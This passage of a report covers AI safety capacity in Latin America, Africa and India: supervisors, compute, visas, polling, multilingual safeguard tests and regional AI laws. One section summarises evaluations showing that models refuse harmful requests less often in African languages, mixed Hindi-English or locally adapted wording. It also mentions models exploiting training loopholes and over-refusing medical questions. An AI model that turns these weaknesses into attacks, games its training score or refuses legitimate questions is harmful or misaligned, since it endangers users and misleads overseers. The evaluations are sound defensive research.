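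Machine learning researchers publish their best work mainly at conferences, and 80,000 Hours's benchmark for entering a top PhD programme is based on conference and workshop papers. A professor under the 2018 rules therefore had little reason to help a student meet that benchmark. The IITs set their own standards, and in January 2025 the commission proposed dropping the points system. Where the incentive to publish in journals remains, a student could offer to write up the same experiment for a journal afterwards.

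### No permanent safety laboratory in Latin America

A Brazilian researcher who mapped Latin American work in 2026 found no university laboratory devoted to technical AI safety with permanent academic posts and its own computing power. The region has strong groups in machine learning and language processing. A student who wants to study how neural networks work internally can probably find a professor who understands the mathematics, but not one who can judge which safety questions are worth several years of study.

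A student could work with a local professor on a related subject and find a second adviser abroad. Brazilian researchers have built many tests of how well language models answer questions from university entrance, law and medical exams. Researchers at Mexican, Peruvian and Uruguayan universities have worked on machine translation for Indigenous languages such as Quechua and Guaraní. These projects measure what models can do, and a student would learn from them how to design an evaluation. The Federal University of Goiás, in Brazil, also tests models' safety, so it may be the closest match for a student who wants to work on AI safety.

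The Buenos Aires group's research shows that people can produce papers without a laboratory. But the researcher thinks work done in weekend sprints doesn't become a research programme, because nobody has the job of continuing it. A six-month scholarship helps only a little, since a doctorate takes years.

Funding alone might not create a laboratory quickly, because the region's oldest safety effort dates from 2022 and few of the people trained by these efforts can be senior enough to lead one. An established professor in a related field who became interested could start one sooner.

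### Access to computing power

Computing power is distributed even more unequally than supervisors. In 2025, researchers at Oxford University counted only 32 countries with data centres specialised for AI. The same year, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in its sample of large AI clusters, and China about 15%. The sample covered only a fraction of the world's clusters, and companies have built much more since.

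It is hard to tell from a country's share what one student can use. By late 2025, India's government had assembled about 38,000 AI chips and subsidised the price of using one to around 65 rupees (about $0.70) an hour. A 200-hour experiment on one chip would cost $140 at that price, compared with $500 at a commercial price of, say, $2.50 an hour. In Chile, the University of Tarapacá hosts the computers for LatamGPT, but safety researchers can't necessarily use them.

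Many beginners' projects don't need such chips. The honesty experiments at the Chilean Thinkathon used OpenAI's models over the internet, and participants in Bogotá mainly lacked credits to pay for such access. A funder could provide these credits for a few dozen dollars a person. But people far from the big companies can rarely do experiments that involve training large models.

### Visa rules in the United States

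People who decide to leave for the United States face visa rules that have changed repeatedly since 2025. The usual route into a skilled job is the H-1B visa, which an employer applies for on behalf of a worker with at least a bachelor's degree. The government makes 65,000 new visas available a year, plus 20,000 for people with advanced degrees from American institutions. Universities and non-profit research organisations are exempt from this cap, which matters in a field with so many non-profits.

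In September 2025, President Trump ordered employers to pay $100,000 for certain new H-1B workers. According to Pavithran's *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee order*, the usual fees are about $2,000 to $5,000, and the order generally exempted renewals and foreigners already in the United States on student visas. A large AI company could pay that for someone it badly wanted, but for a small non-profit, $100,000 would be nearly three years' pay for a full-time organiser in Buenos Aires.

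Courts have so far blocked the $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas. After 20 states sued, a judge in Massachusetts voided it in June 2026, according to CBS News's *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*. The government appealed, and in September Trump extended the order imposing the fee for another year. On 30 September, a judge in California also barred immigration agencies from enforcing the fee until they follow proper rulemaking procedure, according to IANS's *Second US judge blocks $100,000 H-1B fee* (2026).

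The government had already started such a procedure for a different fee. In August, the Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) proposed charging $103,265 for every application that counts towards the cap. This would include applications for graduates of American universities, whom the first order mostly didn't affect. A Brazilian who took an American master's degree partly to be easier to hire could lose that advantage. Cap-exempt employers wouldn't pay the proposed fee, so it might become much easier for a foreigner to get a job at a university laboratory than at an AI company.

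The fee matters most to Indians, who received 71% of H-1B approvals in the 2024 fiscal year, according to IANS. People born in China received about 12%, and people from the rest of the world received about 17%.

Nationality matters more directly under Proclamation 10998, which took effect on 1 January 2026 and restricts visas for citizens of 39 countries. The State Department's *Suspension of Visa Issuance to Foreign Nationals* (2026) lists 19 countries whose citizens can get almost no visas, including Sudan, one of the two African countries represented in Cape Town's cooperative AI fellowship. Citizens of another 19, including Nigeria, Tanzania, Zambia and Zimbabwe, can't get visitor, student, exchange or immigrant visas. For the remaining country, Turkmenistan, the ban covers only immigrant visas. People with a second passport from an unlisted country are exempt, as are those who already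 held a valid visa when the rules took effect.

Three of the five African cities in Apart's hackathon (Harare, Lusaka and Dodoma) are in listed countries, but none of its Latin American or Asian cities are. Kenya and South Africa aren't on the list either, so it would be wrong to say that African applicants can't get American visas, or to give applicants in Nairobi and Lagos the same visa advice.

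From January 2026, a separate policy stopped immigrant visas, which give permanent residence, for citizens of 75 countries. The State Department's *Immigrant Visa Processing Updates for Nationalities at High Risk* (2026) listed Brazil, Colombia and Nigeria among them. The policy never applied to temporary visas, and a judge struck it down in August, according to ABC News' *Judge strikes down Trump administration policy that suspended immigrant visas* (2026). The ruling helped Brazilians and Colombians but did little for Nigerians because Proclamation 10998 stayed in force, according to WBAP's *Trump’s 75-Country Immigrant Visa Freeze Just Lost In Court* (2026).

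### Britain, and programmes that don't require a move

British rules depend more on salary. In July 2025 the government raised the general salary threshold for a Skilled Worker visa to £41,700 a year, with a lower threshold of £33,400 for some people starting their careers. To sponsor foreigners, the employer needs a licence, which a new non-profit may not have. Most applicants also pay a health charge of £1,035 for each year of the visa. The full amount is due in advance, so an applicant for a three-year visa needs £3,105 upfront unless the employer helps.

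Britain also has a visa that lets recent graduates of top-ranked foreign universities come without a job offer. When it opened in 2022, the list of eligible universities included none in Africa, India or Latin America.

Fellowships differ widely in how open they are to foreigners. In 2025, the Anthropic Fellows Program required people to already have the right to work in the United States, Britain or Canada, and it didn't sponsor visas, though Anthropic does for many of its permanent staff. AI Safety Hub Nigeria names the programme as one of its goals for students, most of whom would have been ineligible under these rules. SPAR and Apart Research work with people remotely, and the Cape Town fellowship is an in-person option for some of those who can't get British or American visas.

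One African trying to move into AI safety policy described repeated rejections from fellowships and mentoring schemes, and wondered if location was the reason. It may have been, but these programmes reject most applicants, wherever they live.

### A route from Lagos to Berkeley

Consider a computer science graduate in Lagos who has only a Nigerian passport and wants a safety job in the Bay Area. Under the rules in force in autumn 2026, she would face these steps:

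1. **Learn the basics.** She can take a free online course, such as the one from AI Safety Hub Nigeria. Her passport makes no difference.
2. **Get research experience.** A short fellowship in Berkeley would normally require a visitor or exchange visa, and she can't get either. She applies to remote programmes, or to Cape Town or London.
3. **Consider an American degree.** She can't get a student visa, so this common way into the American job market is closed.
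4. **Find an employer.** The proclamation doesn't list the H-1B for Nigerians, so a company can still apply for her. It has to hire her from abroad, though, without having seen her work in its office.
5. **Enter the lottery.** If the employer is subject to the cap, it registers her in March for a job that starts in October. The government drew about 35% of registrations in spring 2025. It has since changed the draw to favour better-paid jobs, so a junior hire's odds may be lower.
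6. **Get the visa.** The employer pays the usual fees unless the courts revive the $100,000 charge or the new one takes effect. NAFSA, an association for international education, notes that the immigration agency has also paused final decisions on pending applications from nationals of the listed countries, which could hold her up even after she wins the lottery.
7. **Stay.** An H-1B normally lasts up to six years. She can't get an immigrant visa while the proclamation is in force, so she should plan for the possibility of leaving.

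Suppose, for illustration, that two years of preparation would give her a 20% chance of an offer from a company that enters her in one lottery. With a 35% chance of being selected, her chance of getting through steps 4 and 5 is 0.2 × 0.35, or 7%. If the job is ten times as good as her best option at home, a 7% chance is too low to justify giving up that option for good, but easily high enough to justify losing two years. If she had the same chance of an offer from a cap-exempt university, she would avoid the lottery and her chance would be 20%, before any delays.

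A graduate in São Paulo with the same skills could apply for a visitor, exchange or student visa at steps 2 and 3. She might still be refused, but she could meet employers in person first. Moving to a hub would be expensive and uncertain for her. Advice to start with a fellowship or degree in America is currently close to useless for the graduate in Lagos, and London or remote work is a better first target.

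### Where participants live and what happens to them

Placement rates by country would be the best check on such estimates, but the large programmes don't appear to have published any. BlueDot's total of nearly 1,000 former participants working in AI safety doesn't show how many came from Lagos, or how many of those are still there. MATS has reported that about 80% of its former fellows work in the field. But it selects its fellows very carefully, and this overall figure could hide large differences between those who can work in the United States and those who can't.

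About half the respondents to past rounds of the EA Survey, a questionnaire for people involved in effective altruism, lived in the United States or Britain. The survey reaches people mostly through the movement's own websites, newsletters and groups, so it probably misses some people who have little contact with the hubs. It also covers the whole movement, not only AI safety.

A programme could make its figures far more useful by publishing, for each country or region, how many people applied, how many finished, how many had a safety job two years later, and how many of those with jobs had left their home country. It would have to group small countries together to protect people's privacy.

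The last number matters because people disagree about whether emigration is a loss. Few people in a country such as Colombia have the technical expertise, so each one who leaves is a possible supervisor lost. Someone who stayed might spend half of a forty-hour week teaching and advising students. If each emigrant gives two hours a week to people at home, it takes ten emigrants to provide the same number of hours.

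That comparison assumes she would have become a safety researcher if she had stayed. In a country with no laboratory, she might have worked for a bank, in which case even two hours a week would be a gain. She might also return with skills and contacts, as the organisers of the Argentine scholarship did.

The prospect of emigrating can also encourage people to train. The economists Paolo Abarcar and Caroline Theoharides studied the Philippines when the United States gave more visas to foreign nurses in the early 2000s. For each additional nurse who left, about nine more people qualified, so the country ended up with more nurses. The Philippines had private nursing colleges that could expand quickly and hospitals where nurses who stayed could work. AI safety has no equivalent of either in most LMICs, so there is little reason to expect a similar effect. Visa bans could also remove the incentive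 to train without easing the shortage of teachers.

For now, a programme should probably help people leave if they want to and make it easy for them to keep helping. For example, it could ask each person who leaves to mentor one student by video. This would cost little, and after a few years the programme would know how many had done it.

### What polls say about hopes and fears

People who stay in their home countries or return to them have to explain AI safety to audiences that may feel differently about AI than people in Berkeley do. The polling company Ipsos surveyed 32 countries for *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* and found more excitement about AI in Asia and Latin America and more nervousness in Europe and North America.

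*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries. In the median country, 34% of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, 16% were more excited than concerned, and 42% were equally concerned and excited. Concern was among the highest in Brazil, the United States and Italy, where about half of adults were more concerned than excited.

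The questions may explain part of the difference. Ipsos has usually asked about excitement and nervousness separately, whereas Pew asked people to weigh one against the other. A Brazilian who is excited about AI but even more worried about it could therefore count as excited in the Ipsos results and as mainly worried in Pew's.

Ipsos and Pew also use different samples. Ipsos mostly uses online panels, and it warns that in countries such as Brazil, Mexico and South Africa, panel members are more urban, educated and affluent than the general population. Respondents need a good internet connection and must be comfortable filling in forms. Pew usually interviews people face to face in middle-income countries.

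Suppose that 40% of a country's adults would join online survey panels, and that 70% of this group are excited about AI, compared with 40% of everyone else. An online poll would find 70% excited, but the true figure is 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 40% = 52%. Adjusting the sample for age and sex wouldn't correct this if young people with internet access think differently from young people without it. The online figure may still be more useful to an organiser recruiting at a university, because the students probably resemble the panel more than the country as a whole.

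Pew's figures on awareness matter at least as much for outreach. Poushter and colleagues report that about half of adults in the United States, Germany, France and Japan had heard a lot about AI, compared with 14% in India and 12% in Kenya. So an organiser in Kenya can't assume, as 80,000 Hours does, that many listeners are already worried, and may first have to explain what AI is.

Where people are hopeful about AI, a message written for worried Americans may sound like a demand that a poorer country give up something useful. An organiser could start with something people want, such as a medical chatbot, and explain what would make it safe to rely on, before moving on to systems that are harder to control. Officials may then remember the benefits and forget the rest, as Araujo feared in Brazil. Polls can't show which message would work, because they measure what people think before they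 hear it.

The choice of speaker may matter as well. Poushter and colleagues found that more people trusted their own country or the European Union to regulate AI than trusted the United States or China. This is a reason for an organiser in Brazil to invite a Brazilian professor to speak instead of a visitor from San Francisco, even if the visitor knows more about the technology.

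## Experiments on whether model safeguards hold across languages and settings

An organiser in Kenya who introduces AI safety through a medical chatbot may soon have to say whether the chatbot is as safe in Swahili as in English. Researchers can study this with controlled experiments, which are rare in the rest of this subject. The experiments test the assumption that safety work done mostly in English also protects people who use AI in other languages and places. Because they test models, they provide no evidence about whether a London fellowship would work in Nairobi, whether a student should emigrate, or what to advise a ministry.

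### How to compare languages fairly

A model's safeguards are the training and filters that make it refuse harmful requests. Researchers put the same harmful requests to a model in English and in other languages, and compare how often it refuses. They should also include harmless requests, because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on the harmful ones but be useless.

Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful requests in English but only 35% to 55% in four West African languages. This is weak evidence. There were only 14 requests per language, so one answer moves the rate by seven percentage points. The English requests were also blunter than the others, so the wording changed along with the language. Faruna's program recognised refusals mostly by English phrases, so it could count a refusal in Yoruba as compliance.

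*AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger design, covering English and ten African languages. A language model generated situations set in particular countries and, for each one, two harmful and two harmless requests, so the intention changed while the setting stayed the same. Native speakers checked the situations, labels and translations. This produced about 1,000 test requests per language.

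Some answers neither refuse nor help, usually because the model hasn't understood the request. *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts these separately as "deflections". Without this category, a researcher might mistake a model's confusion for good judgement.

Most researchers have another AI model grade the answers, and the grader may be weak in the language too. In TukaBench, the grader agreed with native speakers on 80% of Swahili answers but only 57% of Amharic ones.

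### Whether the gap has narrowed

In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), government AI institutes from Singapore, Kenya, Britain and elsewhere tested two older models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. They translated more than 6,000 prompts, and people reviewed the answers. On average, 85% of one model's answers were acceptable, compared with 74% of the other's. Results in every language were within about 10% to 15% of those in English.

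On privacy, both models did better in at least one other language than in English. In Swahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points on a single type of harm, so someone choosing a chatbot for Swahili speakers would need results for the specific model they are considering.

TukaBench is the best test of whether newer models have improved. Akinode and colleagues put 543 harmful requests to 16 models in English and several African languages. The table shows some of the results, with the African-language figures averaged over Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Chichewa, Swahili and Yoruba.

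| Model | Refused, English | Refused, African languages | Harmful answers, English | Harmful answers, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 56.3% | 17.8% | 39.9% | 38.1% |
| GPT-4o | 79.0% | 60.7% | 16.5% | 23.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 90.7% | 83.1% | 5.8% | 9.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.0% | 43.4% | 13.9% | 32.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83.2% | 63.4% | 9.4% | 10.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80.7% | 79.9% | 10.9% | 7.5% |
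| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.0% | 53.6% | 2.1% | 2.4% |
| Average of all 16 | 78.1% | 62.7% | 15.8% | 17.2% |

The gap in refusals narrowed across OpenAI's models, from 38 points for GPT-3.5 to 18 for GPT-4o and 8 for GPT-5.2. A company's newest models can also differ a great deal from one another. Claude Opus 4.8 had almost no gap, Claude Sonnet 5 had one of 20 points, and Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, had one nearly as large as GPT-3.5's.

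Across all 16 models, refusal rates were about 15 percentage points lower in the African languages than in English. Deflections, which are useless answers, accounted for 14 of those points, so harmful answers rose only slightly. But a model that learns these languages better may start giving harmful answers to requests that used to confuse it. On one set of Amharic requests, xAI's Grok 4.3 deflected far less often than Grok 3 but gave harmful answers 18% of the time, up from 13%.

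The results also differ widely between languages, which the averages don't show. Native speakers labelled answers to 50 harmful requests in each of six languages. By their count, GPT-5.2 refused 80% in Swahili and only 18% in Amharic. Across the six languages, an average of 26% of its answers were harmful, down from 47% for GPT-4o. These 50 requests may have been harder than the rest, so the figures aren't comparable with those in the table, but they confirm that GPT-5.2 improved on GPT-4o.

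AfriGuard covers some newer models. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 98.8 out of 100 in English and 96.7 in the African languages for handling harmful and harmless requests safely. The grader, GPT-5.6 Sol, is also an OpenAI model, so the scores may be biased in Luna's favour. Small models that anyone can download did much worse. Llama 3.1 8B scored 76 in English and 32 in the African languages, and Qwen3.5 4B scored 78 and 36. A clinic with little money or a poor internet connection might well choose a small model, because it can run one on its own computer.

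Anthropic found minimal differences between seven languages for Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Section 8*, a third party's summary of the company's safety report. The seven included Hindi and Arabic but no language from sub-Saharan Africa, so the finding doesn't show whether the same is true for Hausa or Igbo.

Safeguards can also fail by refusing legitimate questions. *HealMed* (2026) tested this with medical questions in nine languages. GPT-4o refused 1.5% of the questions in Swahili, 2% in Zulu and none in English. The three newer models refused almost no questions in any language.

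The gap has narrowed a lot in some of the best commercial models, but it remains wide in other recent models and in most small models that people can run themselves.

### Why safeguards weaken outside English

One explanation is that models don't understand the request, which fits the many deflections in TukaBench. Another is that they recognise the harm but don't refuse. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) found that harmful requests could still be told from harmless ones by models' internal activity in languages with little training data. The signal was weaker in those languages, though, and the models often answered anyway. Both explanations could be true, since a model may understand Swahili well enough to answer a request but understand Amharic too poorly.

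Whether a model refuses a harmful request can depend on the request's local details as well as its language. Akinode and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a standard set of harmful requests in English and translated into seven African languages. It refused 99% in English and about 93% in the African languages. When they adapted the requests to include African names, places and institutions, refusals fell to 90% in English and 82% in the African languages. For this model, changing the setting made at least as much difference as changing the language. But the adapted requests were also more detailed than the originals, which might explain part of the drop.

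Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee (2026) brought together four of their own studies in *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide*. In the first, they and their colleagues tested open models such as Llama and Qwen with 3,150 translated requests across ten languages. The models gave far more unsafe answers in languages such as Bengali, Swahili and Javanese than in English.

A second study tested sentences that mix two languages, as many people in India do with Hindi and English. Models complied with about 9% of harmful requests in English and about 69% in mixed language. The researchers traced the increase to the models' attention shifting away from the words that mark a request as harmful. Their correction recovered about 80% of the lost safety, which would lower compliance with harmful mixed-language requests from 69% to roughly 21%.

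TukaBench found a smaller problem with mixed-language requests. The six models tested gave harmful answers to 10% to 24% of requests that mixed English with an African language, slightly less than when the same requests were entirely in the African language. The Indian study used different languages, models and requests, so the two results don't contradict each other, but 69% is not a general rate for today's models.

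Fixes made in English may not work in other languages either. In another of the four studies, researchers used English to correct facts inside a model, and the corrections often failed to carry over to Hindi, Tamil and Kannada. A company that fixes a dangerous error in English should therefore test the fix in every language it supports.

### Whom the safeguards protect

Refusals also depend on which group a request targets. In *Safety Is Not Universal*, Brito, Rios and colleagues (2026) describe MiJaBench, which they built at the Federal University of Goiás in Brazil from 43,961 requests, in English and Portuguese, for hateful text about 16 groups. They gave the requests to 14 models and had three models vote on whether each answer was harmful. The vote matched human reviewers' judgments about 90% of the time.

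Within a single model, refusal rates differed by up to 42% depending on the group targeted. In English, models refused requests targeting Black people about 12 points more often than average and requests targeting disabled people about 8 points less often. In Portuguese, these differences shrank to 5 and 4 points.

Larger models weren't fairer. Overall refusals rose from 2% in the Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to 16% in the one with 32 billion. The larger model refused 31% of requests targeting Black people but only 7% or 8% of those targeting people with mental or physical disabilities.

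Brito and colleagues think models have learned to protect groups prominent in American debates instead of what makes a text hateful. The smaller differences in Portuguese fit this, but they could also arise because the team took its English and Portuguese examples from different collections. Requests about different groups varied in more than the group's name, so some may have been easier to recognise as hateful. MiJaBench also has no harmless requests, so it can't show whether a model that protects one group well also refuses innocent questions about it. The models it tested, such as GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are older than most of those in TukaBench.

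The team also tried a remedy, giving a small Llama model extra training on good and bad answers but leaving out every example about Native Americans. The model's refusal rate for requests targeting Native Americans still rose from 32% to 73%. The right training can evidently teach a model something more general than a list of protected groups.

### The portability trap

A model that refused every harmful request in every language could still do harm in a setting its testers never considered. In *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations*, Ireri, Abungu and colleagues (2026) argue that people can fall into the portability trap with safety tests too, by assuming that a result from one setting holds in another. Ireri and Abungu work at the ILINA Program in Kenya.

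One framework divides a risk into a hazard (the source of danger), a vulnerability (a weakness that lets the danger do harm) and exposure (where the two meet). An example is the World Health Organization's campaign against malaria, which began in 1955 and used much the same strategy everywhere, although vulnerability and exposure to the disease differed between regions. The campaign succeeded in many regions but failed in Africa, where weak health services had to treat existing patients while money went to eradication.

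AI could repeat this pattern in clinics. Only about 40% of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity. The region has 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people, compared with the 4.45 that the World Health Organization considers necessary. In January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a $50 million project to bring AI tools to 1,000 clinics in Rwanda and other African countries.

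Suppose a doctor checks a chatbot's advice and catches 95 of every 100 serious errors, so five reach patients. In a clinic where staff shortages and power cuts let the doctor check only half the cases, she catches 47 or 48, and more than 50 reach patients. The same model then does about ten times as much harm, which a test of its answers alone would not detect.

In *ASTRA*, Aggarwal, Basotia and colleagues (2026) make a similar case for India. Western lists of AI risks leave out caste bias, and many Indians use initials to hide their caste, which complicates tests for bias and privacy. The lists may also focus on self-driving cars when the more pressing risk in India is a system that wrongly denies people welfare.

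Neither group measured how often a model that passed a Western test went on to cause harm in Africa or India. The last of the four studies that Banerjee and colleagues summarise provides some more direct evidence that standard tests miss problems. In that study, which covered 11 cultures, small and medium-sized models looked safe on standard measures of toxic language, but local reviewers judged some of their answers insensitive or harmful.

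Ireri and colleagues suggest affordable ways to design better tests. AI specialists abroad could estimate what a model can do, while local experts on health or conflict estimate what would happen if someone used those capabilities. They also suggest that testers consider people who never go online, since AI-written incitement could reach them by radio or text message.

### Severe harm as a share of GDP

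Testers who look for the worst harms need to define them. Ireri and colleagues call a risk severe if AI could cause thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or losses worth 5% of a country's GDP. The harm must also be fairly sudden and wouldn't have happened without AI. Anthropic and OpenAI instead set their economic thresholds at hundreds of billions of dollars, and laws in California and New York use $1 billion.

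| Country | GDP | 5% of GDP | A $200 billion loss as a share of GDP | A $1 billion loss as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | $3.6 trillion | $180 billion | 6% | 0.03% |
| Kenya | $130 billion | $6.5 billion | 154% | 0.8% |
| São Tomé and Príncipe | $822 million | $41 million | 24,000% | 122% |

A $50 billion loss from a disaster in Kenya would equal 38% of the country's annual output but be well below the companies' threshold. Kenya has about $10 billion in foreign reserves, so it would probably need years of international help. After a $200 billion loss, Britain could borrow much of what it needed and would get some of the rest from insurers.

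The proposed threshold of five per cent of GDP is stricter than California's $1 billion only in economies smaller than $20 billion, so it would be looser for Kenya. It also misses losses spread across many countries. If an AI failure cost 20 Kenya-sized economies $5 billion each, the total would be $100 billion, but no single country's loss would count as severe.

Ireri and colleagues chose 5% because they think a country could probably recover from such a loss, while smaller losses are too common to count as severe. They accept that the exact figure is debatable. They don't adjust the number of deaths for population, although a thousand deaths would be a far greater share of São Tomé's people than of Nigeria's. Their definition covers only sudden harms, so it leaves out slow ones, such as credit scores shutting out informal workers, which Liz Orembo fears will happen.

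### Whether misalignment differs between countries

Ireri and colleagues reach a different conclusion about misalignment, in which a model pursues something other than what its makers intended. They consider three places where a distinctly African kind could arise:

- **The training process.** Developers everywhere use the same mathematics to adjust a model towards a higher score. If it can raise its score through a loophole, it may do so in Lagos or London.
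- **The model's design.** Developers in Africa use the same basic designs as developers elsewhere, with the same weaknesses.
- **The data.** Languages, values and living conditions do differ. But a model that behaves badly when it meets unfamiliar data has a general weakness, which African data may simply bring to light.

They argue, rather than show by experiment, that Africa is more likely to expose universal failures than to produce its own kinds of misalignment. The claim is partly true by definition, because they would presumably classify a new fault in a model trained on African data as another case of a general problem.

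Still, several of the experiments fit their view. The internal signal for harm persisted in languages with little training data, and the Brazilian team's extra training carried over to a group it had left out. Azime and colleagues trained a small filter for harmful requests using standard methods with little adaptation, but they needed African data to do it. The filter did about as well as models up to 30 times larger.

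If Ireri and colleagues are right, core technical research should apply across countries more readily than testing practice does. A student in Nairobi who wants to know why models exploit loopholes can build on a paper from Berkeley, and her results should be useful in Berkeley too. A colleague who tests a clinic's chatbot can reuse software and statistics from abroad, but she has to find out who uses the chatbot, in which language, and what they do when the power fails. Her findings may also help developers elsewhere, because a weakness that is obvious in Amharic could exist unnoticed in English.

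### Who designs the tests and who runs them

Knowing local conditions isn't enough to evaluate AI independently if someone else controls the equipment. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined the records of 12 African evaluation projects and three joint tests by government AI institutes. In one joint test in 2025, Kenya's institute wrote tasks about fraud and phishing and translated test data into Swahili, while Singapore and Britain led the main testing. The records don't show that Kenya ran any models, but it may have been able to.

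Poverty is probably only part of the reason. The institutes that led each joint test also ran the models, and most of the other members were from high-income countries.

In the African projects, teams that designed their own tests but depended on others for computing power, money or access to models were at most partly independent. This follows partly from how Adan and colleagues define independence, but such dependence is also a practical problem. A company that gives a laboratory free access can withdraw it before the next model comes out, and the laboratory then can't repeat its test. A funder could guard against this by paying for several years of computing power and model access along with the first dataset.

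## Which laws and government institutes countries adopted

A government that can't run its own tests of AI models can still pass a law, found an institute or join an international body. Policy advice from the hubs usually recommends regulating the companies that develop advanced AI, setting up an AI safety institute (a government body that tests advanced systems or advises on their risks), and working with other governments. Public records show which countries have taken these steps, but seldom who persuaded them or whether anything changed afterwards.

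### Brazil's bill is still waiting

Brazil's AI bill, PL 2338, goes further than any other in Latin America. The Senate passed it on 10 December 2024 and sent it to the lower house, the Chamber of Deputies, in March 2025, according to the Senado Federal's official record, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*. The Chamber had not voted on it by early December 2026.

In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, said that deputies were still drafting their version and needed to talk to the Senate first (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). A month later Congress postponed the vote until after the October elections (Startupi, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*, 2026). By October the bill had 37 other proposals attached to it (Senado Notícias, *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*,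 2026), and in November it was still moving through the Chamber (Caldero, *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright*, 2026).

The Chamber could still vote on the bill this year. Motta has announced three weeks of intensive voting before the recess on 23 December, as Grandi (2026) reported in *Motta anuncia esforço concentrado na Câmara para encerrar votações do ano*. If deputies don't get to the bill, it should carry over to the new Chamber in February, because the house's rules keep Senate bills active when a legislature ends. If deputies change the bill significantly, it goes back to the Senate.

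Deputies were willing to regulate foreign technology companies even while the AI bill was delayed. In the first days of December they passed a competition bill that could put Meta, Amazon, Apple, Alphabet and Microsoft under special antitrust rules, according to The Rio Times' *Brazil's Lower House Passes Big Tech Bill* (2026). Brazil's electoral court also acted without waiting for the AI bill, imposing strict rules on AI for the 2026 campaign. Someone who followed the advice to "regulate AI" by talking only to legislators would have missed the court's rules, which took effect first.

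### What Latin America copied from Europe

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few, such as scoring citizens on their behaviour, and puts heavy duties on "high-risk" ones such as hiring and credit. Brazil's bill, Chile's bill and Peru's rules follow this design and cite the European law. Peru passed its law in 2023, before the EU had finished its own, but set out most of the detail in a 2025 regulation. Peru's rules were the first binding general AI rules to take effect in Latin America.

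| | EU AI Act | Brazil, PL 2338 | Peru, Law 31814 and regulation | Chile, Bill 16821-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law; main high-risk duties postponed to 2027 and 2028 | Passed by the Senate, pending in the Chamber | In force | Still a bill in mid-2026 |
| Banned and high-risk uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Extra duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Yes, based on capabilities | Yes, based on effects on rights | No | No |
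| Compute threshold | 10²⁵ calculations | No | No | No |
| Loss of control | In the preamble and a voluntary code | No | No | No |

General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can perform many tasks. Under the European law, developers of the most capable ones must test them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Loss of control appears only in the law's preamble and in a voluntary code of practice, so even the original law is fairly cautious on this point.

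Brazil's bill also uses the phrase "systemic risk", but to mean possible harm from general-purpose and generative systems "with a significant impact on individual and social fundamental rights", according to DataGuidance. European regulators can usually tell before a model's release whether the extra duties apply by asking how much computing power went into it. Brazilian regulators would have to judge the model's likely effects. They could argue that a model able to help someone make a biological weapon threatens the right to life, but a company could reply that nobody has used it that way.

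Brazilians also made their own changes. AI developers would have to pay copyright owners, as Caldero notes, whereas the European law requires a copyright policy and a summary of training data. Brazil's bill and Peru's rules both ban some autonomous weapons, which the European law doesn't cover because it exempts military uses. The first article of Brazil's bill (National Congress, 2024) lists innovation and competitiveness among the law's aims, alongside fundamental rights, and exempts people who use AI privately for non-economic purposes.

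Before the Senate voted, the senator in charge of Brazil's bill removed protections for workers, including provisions on mass layoffs, after requests from the national industry confederation, according to Data Privacy Brasil's *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil*. Both European lawyers and Brazilian employers therefore influenced the bill, which makes it more than a translation of the European one.

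Peru's rules are already in force, so they are the easiest to check for isomorphic mimicry, the copying of form without function. The test will be whether the responsible office investigates anyone and orders a change. Counting the articles that match the European text would show how closely the drafters followed it, but not whether the rules are enforced.

### A gap or a sensible omission

A compute threshold would probably catch no developer based in Peru or Chile. A common rule of thumb estimates the calculations needed to train a language model as

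`C ≈ 6 × N × D`

where `N` is the number of parameters and `D` is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. Suppose a regional project trained a model with 70 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. That would take about 6 × 7×10¹⁰ × 10¹² = 4.2×10²³ calculations, roughly 4% of the European threshold. Every model above the line would be foreign, so the rule would be only as strong as Peru's power over OpenAI, Google or Alibaba.

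Peru may also get some of the benefit without its government hiring anyone. If a company tests a model to satisfy the EU and then sells the same model in Peru, Peruvians are safer too. But this depends on the EU enforcing its rules and on companies offering the same product everywhere. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its models from the EU and released them elsewhere, so Latin America can receive a model that never had to meet European requirements.

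A large middle-income country has some leverage over AI companies. In July 2024 Brazil's data protection authority ordered Meta to stop training AI on Brazilians' posts or face a daily fine. Meta suspended some of its AI features in the country, then agreed to tell users about the training and make it easier to opt out, and the authority lifted the ban in August. Brazil won this concession within two months using an existing privacy law, but the concession was about Brazilians' data. It would be much harder to make Meta change how it tests a model for dangerous abilities before release, since the company could delay launching the product in Brazil instead.

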